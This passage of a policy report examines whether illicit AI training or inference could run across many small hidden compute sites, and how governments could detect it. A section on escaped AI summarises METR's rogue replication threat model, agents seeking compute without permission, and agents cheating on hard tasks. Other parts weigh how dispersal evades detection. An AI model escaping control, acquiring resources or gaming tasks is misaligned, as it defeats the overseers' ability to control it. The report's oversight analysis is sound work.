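The main limit is memory, because each site must hold the whole model. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, the download page for an open model with 250 billion parameters, gives examples that assume eight chips with at least 141 gigabytes each, or more than 1,100 gigabytes in total. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the rest is for the text the model is working on. Matching that total with 80-gigabyte H100s would take about 15 chips per copy, so the pool of ten 100-chip sites could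 hold around 60 copies. Each copy can work on many tasks at once.

Compressing a model's weights reduces the memory needed to run it. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. To fit in that memory, the weights have to be stored at about 6 bits each or less.

If a model is too big for any one site, a developer can divide its layers among several. Prime Intellect did this to generate training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project. But each token must then pass through all the sites before the model can begin the next. With four sites and a delay of 50 milliseconds between each pair, the model could produce at most five tokens per second per answer, and a 10,000-token answer would take more than half an hour. The sites could work on many answers at the same time, so the total output might still be high.

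More copies of a model can complete more tasks, but they do not enable it to do a task that it could not do before. A pool that runs existing models is therefore most useful for work that divides into many separate parts.

### Dependence on an existing model

All these savings depend on someone else having paid for pretraining. The pool has to start from a model whose weights are openly available or stolen, and the quality of that model matters a lot.

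*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested how much a model trained with reinforcement learning still relies on the original model's abilities. An original model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, with some of its tokens replaced by the choices of a version that had undergone reinforcement learning. Replacing about 4.5% of the tokens raised the score from 12.5% to 23.1%, matching the trained version's score. The original model could evidently already write most of each solution. This suggests that reinforcement learning gets much of its effect from abilities that pretraining has already produced, though a model this small may not be representative.

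Supervised fine-tuning can add more than reinforcement learning, though it often relies on another strong model. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 12.3% on AIME 2024. OpenThinker2, a version of that model that others had fine-tuned on worked solutions, scored 53.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested two models that others had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a less finished version of the Alibaba model, and the better one scored 19.7%. They conclude that fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models brings reliable gains. A small developer that can obtain such solutions doesn't need the larger model's weights.

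In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by some months. A patient developer may therefore find it far cheaper to wait for the next open release than to assemble a pool for pretraining. Companies are still releasing large open models, such as Solar Open2 and Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter Beam, which came out in October 2026. The lag between closed and open models matters more if a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, because governments and companies then have some time to prepare.

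Someone who stole the weights of a leading model could use it right away, without a pretraining run that a regulator could detect. The thief would still need enough memory at each site to run the model.

### Compute for an escaped AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a case in which no human organises the pool. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), AI agents escape human control, acquire resources and multiply. They would need compute mainly to run more copies of themselves, because they already have working weights and can multiply without pretraining a new model. METR's earlier term for the danger, "autonomous replication and adaptation", also covers agents that change to meet new circumstances, which could require some compute for further training.

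Separate copies need little contact with one another, so they could run at scattered sites. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary, reports METR's view that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents. The memory requirement makes this scenario harder to achieve, because an agent that needs eight data-centre chips per copy cannot spread to ordinary home computers and would have to rent, buy or break into much scarcer machines.

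According to the same summary, METR decided to concentrate on broader abilities, such as adaptation and general autonomy, rather than prioritize a separate test threshold for rogue replication. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the wider aim of assessing the near-term, industry-wide risk of losing control of frontier AI.

In 2026 METR examined whether AI agents could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that develop them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that an agent might seek more compute without permission because training rewards models for pursuing a task aggressively, by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent that misused its developer's own data centre would already have access to powerful chips and a copy of the weights, so it would not need a pool of hidden sites.

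## Whether many small sites remove the need for one large haven

A developer that wants to train a large model against the wishes of other governments could get four things from a haven: space and electricity for all its chips in one place, fast links between the chips, a shared repair team, and protection from seizure. A pool of small sites offers something different in each case.

| What a haven offers | What a dispersed pool has instead |
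|---|---|
| Space and power in one place | Many modest power supplies, which are easier to obtain than one huge one |
| Fast internal links | Slow links between sites, at the cost of extra compute |
| A shared repair team | Technicians who travel between sites, or separate staff at each one |
| Protection from seizure | Secrecy |

Dispersed sites can replace a haven's power supply fairly well, and low-communication training lets the developer do without fast links between them, though repairs become harder. But dispersal does not provide protection from seizure, which is what makes a place a haven.

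A haven does not have to be secret. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide because of their size and power use. Other governments would therefore have time to respond. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks those governments might manage a small number of uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. A hidden pool does depend on secrecy, because the police can enter its sites as soon as they know the address.

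The pool has to stay secret only until the training run ends. The finished model can run on a few GPUs, as Barnett notes, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Governments that discovered the sites a month after that could seize the chips, but they could not confirm that the developer had deleted every copy of the model.

A state can also combine the two arrangements by hiding many sites on its own territory and keeping foreign inspectors out. Barnett mentions that governments may refuse to let others track the chips in their military data centres.

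### How dispersal could protect a run

Small sites are harder to notice. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably still fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a 100-chip site uses about as much as a small housing development.

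Finding a site does not necessarily reveal its purpose either. A cluster of 100 chips could belong to a university or an ordinary company, and the building does not show that the chips are training one replica in a much larger run.

Compute structuring, which splits a run among cloud providers, creates the same problem with rented chips. Providers could look for signs of a split run in how much data a customer's machines exchange and with which internet addresses. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless providers share information, but they also cite a 2025 paper in which Seferis and Fist say detection is probably feasible.

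A dispersed run can also survive a raid if it uses a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which continues training when sites are missing. Closing one of 50 equal sites would remove 2% of the computing power and make a 100-day run take about two days longer.

Kryś and colleagues worry most about how to shut down a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines coordinate with one another and replace those that fail. Authorities would have no obvious operator to hold responsible and no single machine to switch off. In July 2025 most networks still had a server through which all the replicas synchronised, an organisation that assigned the work, or both. A secret pool with one owner might be harder to find than a public network of volunteers, but it would have an organisation in charge, so investigators would know whom to stop once they identified the owner.

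### What each extra site gives away

Every site needs chips, a building, electricity, an internet connection and people to install and repair the machines. Each of these leaves behind a contract or a payment and involves suppliers, landlords and technicians who owe the project no loyalty.

Rahman observes that a small team inside one secure facility could in principle handle a centralised run, whereas hundreds or thousands of sites require a large workforce, any member of which could report the project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a pool of tens of thousands of sites and concludes that its owner could never be sure that every technician would stay silent.

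The purchases would be large too. Rahman estimates that, under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, a secret training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would cost about $441 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several billion dollars. He thinks authorities in market economies would easily detect private purchases on that scale.

Large chip purchases may not always be caught in time. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If the allegation is true, a purchase far larger than most pools would need went through before anyone stopped it. But Huawei is a giant company, so its case is better evidence of what a state or a national champion could do than of what a smaller group could.

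The sites must also work together, which gives investigators links to trace. Decoupled DiLoCo depends on its syncer, Covenant AI's participants exchanged updates through one company's storage, and INTELLECT-2's contributors all worked for one training cluster. Anyone who gained access to one of these shared services could learn about many sites. Rahman says that even a single site may hold evidence that exposes the others. He advises authorities to inspect all the suspected sites at the same time, because a training run that tolerates the loss of some sites could continue through a series of separate raids.

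### A simple model of discovery

Suppose investigators have a 2% chance per year of finding any given site, and finding one site makes no difference to the others. The probability that all N sites stay hidden for t years is then

P = 0.98^(N × t)

For 50 sites over one year, this gives a probability of 36%. For 950 sites, about the number of 1-megawatt sites needed to match Colossus 2, the probability is about 1 in 200 million. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure.

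The table also includes three other pool sizes: the ten-site example, the 190 sites of 100 chips that could match GPT-4's training run after losses, and the 23,000 sites that could match GPT-6 Astra's.

| Sites | Average number found in a year | All hidden for a year | All hidden for 100 days | Pool survives a year if one discovery in ten exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 95% | 98% |
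| 50 | 1 | 36% | 76% | 90% |
| 190 | 4 | 2% | 35% | 68% |
| 950 | 19 | practically 0 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 23,000 | 460 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A large pool of sites would probably have to stay hidden for about a year, even if the training run took only 100 days, because investigators can start finding sites as soon as the developer begins to buy chips and rent buildings. The pool is much less likely to stay hidden for a year than for 100 days.

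The last column drops the assumption that one discovery ends the run. If q is the chance that a discovered site exposes the whole pool, the pool survives with probability

P = (1 − 0.02q)^(N × t)

If q, the chance that finding one site leads investigators to the rest, is one in ten, a pool of 950 sites would lose about 19 of them in an average year, or 2% of its computing power, and have a 15% chance of avoiding exposure. Because the risk of exposure depends on the number of sites found multiplied by q, investigators gain about as much from doubling their ability to trace connections between sites as from doubling the rate at which they find them.

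It is doubtful that the sites would be discovered independently of one another, and correlation between them can help or hurt the developer. If 50 sites were always discovered together, the chance that all of them stay hidden for a year would rise from 36% to 98%. But the developer would also have a 2% chance of losing all of them at once, which practically never happens if the sites are independent. Real sites would fall somewhere in between, because a suspicious neighbour could expose one site, while an investigation of a chip supplier could expose all of them.

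A shared supplier or storage service also adds a risk that does not depend on the number of sites. If it has a 20% chance per year of exposing the pool, the probability that ten sites stay hidden for a year falls from 82% to 65%. For a small pool, this shared risk can be greater than the combined risk from all the sites.

Assuming that every site has the same risk affects the result less. If 45 of the 50 sites have a 1% risk and the other five have an 11% risk, the average is still 2%, and the probability that all stay hidden falls only from 36.4% to 35.5%.

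The risk of discovery also depends on the size of each site. Dividing a fixed number of chips among ten times as many sites improves secrecy only if investigators are at least about ten times less likely to find each site. That is plausible when the alternative is a data centre visible from space, but less so when the sites are already small, because even a tiny site has a landlord, a supplier and someone who repairs the machines.

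### What governments could do

Rahman has rated several measures for countering dispersed training. His ratings are judgements rather than test results, and they come from the institute that proposed the agreement they are meant to support.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
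| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration limit that also counts memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. Rahman expects it to work especially well against dispersed training, because a dispersed run needs more hardware than a single-site run to get the same result. New chips would be fairly easy to cover, since a handful of factories make nearly all of them.

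The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have likely taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The 190-site pool would need 19,000, or 2 to 19% of that number. Barnett points out more generally that a registry can cover most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large secret run.

Location checks would help authorities keep such a registry accurate. A server at a known place sends a chip a cryptographic question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time until the answer arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d to the chip is at most

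d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. That can rule out another continent but cannot identify a building. If many chips stopped answering, the silence would itself alert the authorities.

Rahman warns that current chips lack this mechanism and that owners cannot add it to many of them. But Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years, provided governments were already tracking them.

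### Location checks in Congress

The US Congress is considering limited location checks in the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China. Exporters would have to verify where advanced chips are and, according to CSIS, report credible evidence that chips have been diverted or tampered with. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the bill would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

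The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

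Security is another concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building a location function into chips would give attackers a new way into the systems that use them.

Others find the bill too weak. It lets the government choose among several types of check, including on-site audits, which the bill describes only as "periodic". Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits should happen at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, since the government would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require security mechanisms on exported chips.

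The requirement Rehman quotes has a more basic limit for hidden pools, because it covers only chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries. The bill could make it harder to assemble a pool from smuggled chips, but that requirement would not reveal a pool that a developer built inside the United States, where most AI computing power is.

### Cloud customers, insiders and inspections

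Cloud providers can check who rents their chips and for what purpose. Large providers already collect data on how heavily customers use their chips and networks, according to Transformer, and a government programme could let them share information about customers who split their work among several companies. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly to deal with the risk. Sharing customer data also raises commercial and privacy concerns, and the checks would not cover a developer that owns its chips.

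Rewards for whistleblowers would become more effective as a pool grew, because more people would know about the pool. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which protects people from retaliation for reporting financial crimes and pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules, and Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. This programme could begin at once because it wouldn't require modifying any chips. MIRI likewise describes whistleblower protections as easy to implement.

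Potential whistleblowers who work for a foreign government are hard to reach. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum. They add that some governments might see cash rewards as paying citizens to betray their country.

Even when authorities know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Chips behave differently when training a model than when running a finished one or doing other work, and MIRI reports research on using these differences to detect hidden training. This could help inspectors monitor declared data centres, but would not help them find hidden ones.

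### A registration limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues combine most of these measures in MIRI's draft international agreement to prevent the development of AI far smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared facility under international monitoring.

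The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. With 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many. A higher limit would leave more computing power unmonitored, while a lower one would force governments to search for smaller clusters.

MIRI tightened the definition because Rahman found that dispersed pools could exceed the training limits. It now covers clusters that exceed 16 H100s in either memory or computing power. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman later estimated that it raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%. The rule forces a developer to set up more small sites, which increases the risk to the whole pool even if many of them remain undiscovered.

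The clusters just above the limit would be the hardest to bring under control. The draft gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters. In an appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters with more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those with more than 100 chips within 100 days. They expect the rest to take up to two years to find, and a secret run could finish in that time.

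Inspections would also be limited. A country would have to grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but other countries could demand this at most 20 times a year, close to the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Twenty is few for a search of hundreds of sites, so each country's own police and regulators, who would face no such cap, would have to do most of the work. Each inspection would also need the consent of both the United States and China, the initial members of the agreement's governing council, so either could block an inspection on its own soil.

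The limit might not stay adequate for long. If training methods improve threefold a year, training that takes 16 chips today would take about five chips after one year and two after two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that makes AI more capable. They write that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Barnett cites estimates of progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so the limit could become outdated much sooner.

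The agreement also faces political objections. It would require monitoring computing facilities and researchers around the world, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers. But they argue that an uncontrolled race to build superhuman AI carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

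### Small, middling and frontier runs

A small run needs neither a haven nor dispersal. The 1,000 H100s in the ten-site example could all be housed at one site, avoiding the losses from dispersal. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a search would find a site that small. Adapting an existing model can take far fewer chips. Under a 16-chip limit, however, a developer would have to declare or hide even a modest cluster.

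Dispersal could matter most for training runs between roughly GPT-4's size and 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching GPT-4 in 100 days would take about 6,000 H100s at one site, close to the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate. Spreading the run over 190 sites would require three times as many chips, but if only one discovery in ten exposed the whole pool, the pool would have a 68% chance of lasting a year. That figure rests on invented risks, and a good registry or a single informer could make the real chance much lower. Still, this is the range in which a rich private group might plausibly have enough chips for the run and few enough sites that discovery isn't almost certain.

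A frontier run probably could not be kept secret. Even with newer hardware and one-megawatt sites, matching GPT-6 Astra would take about 1,100 sites, and in the simple model investigators would find about 22 of them a year. A company would have to trust thousands of people to keep quiet. A state could punish informers and refuse inspections, but its territory would then be a haven, with the chips in many buildings instead of one.
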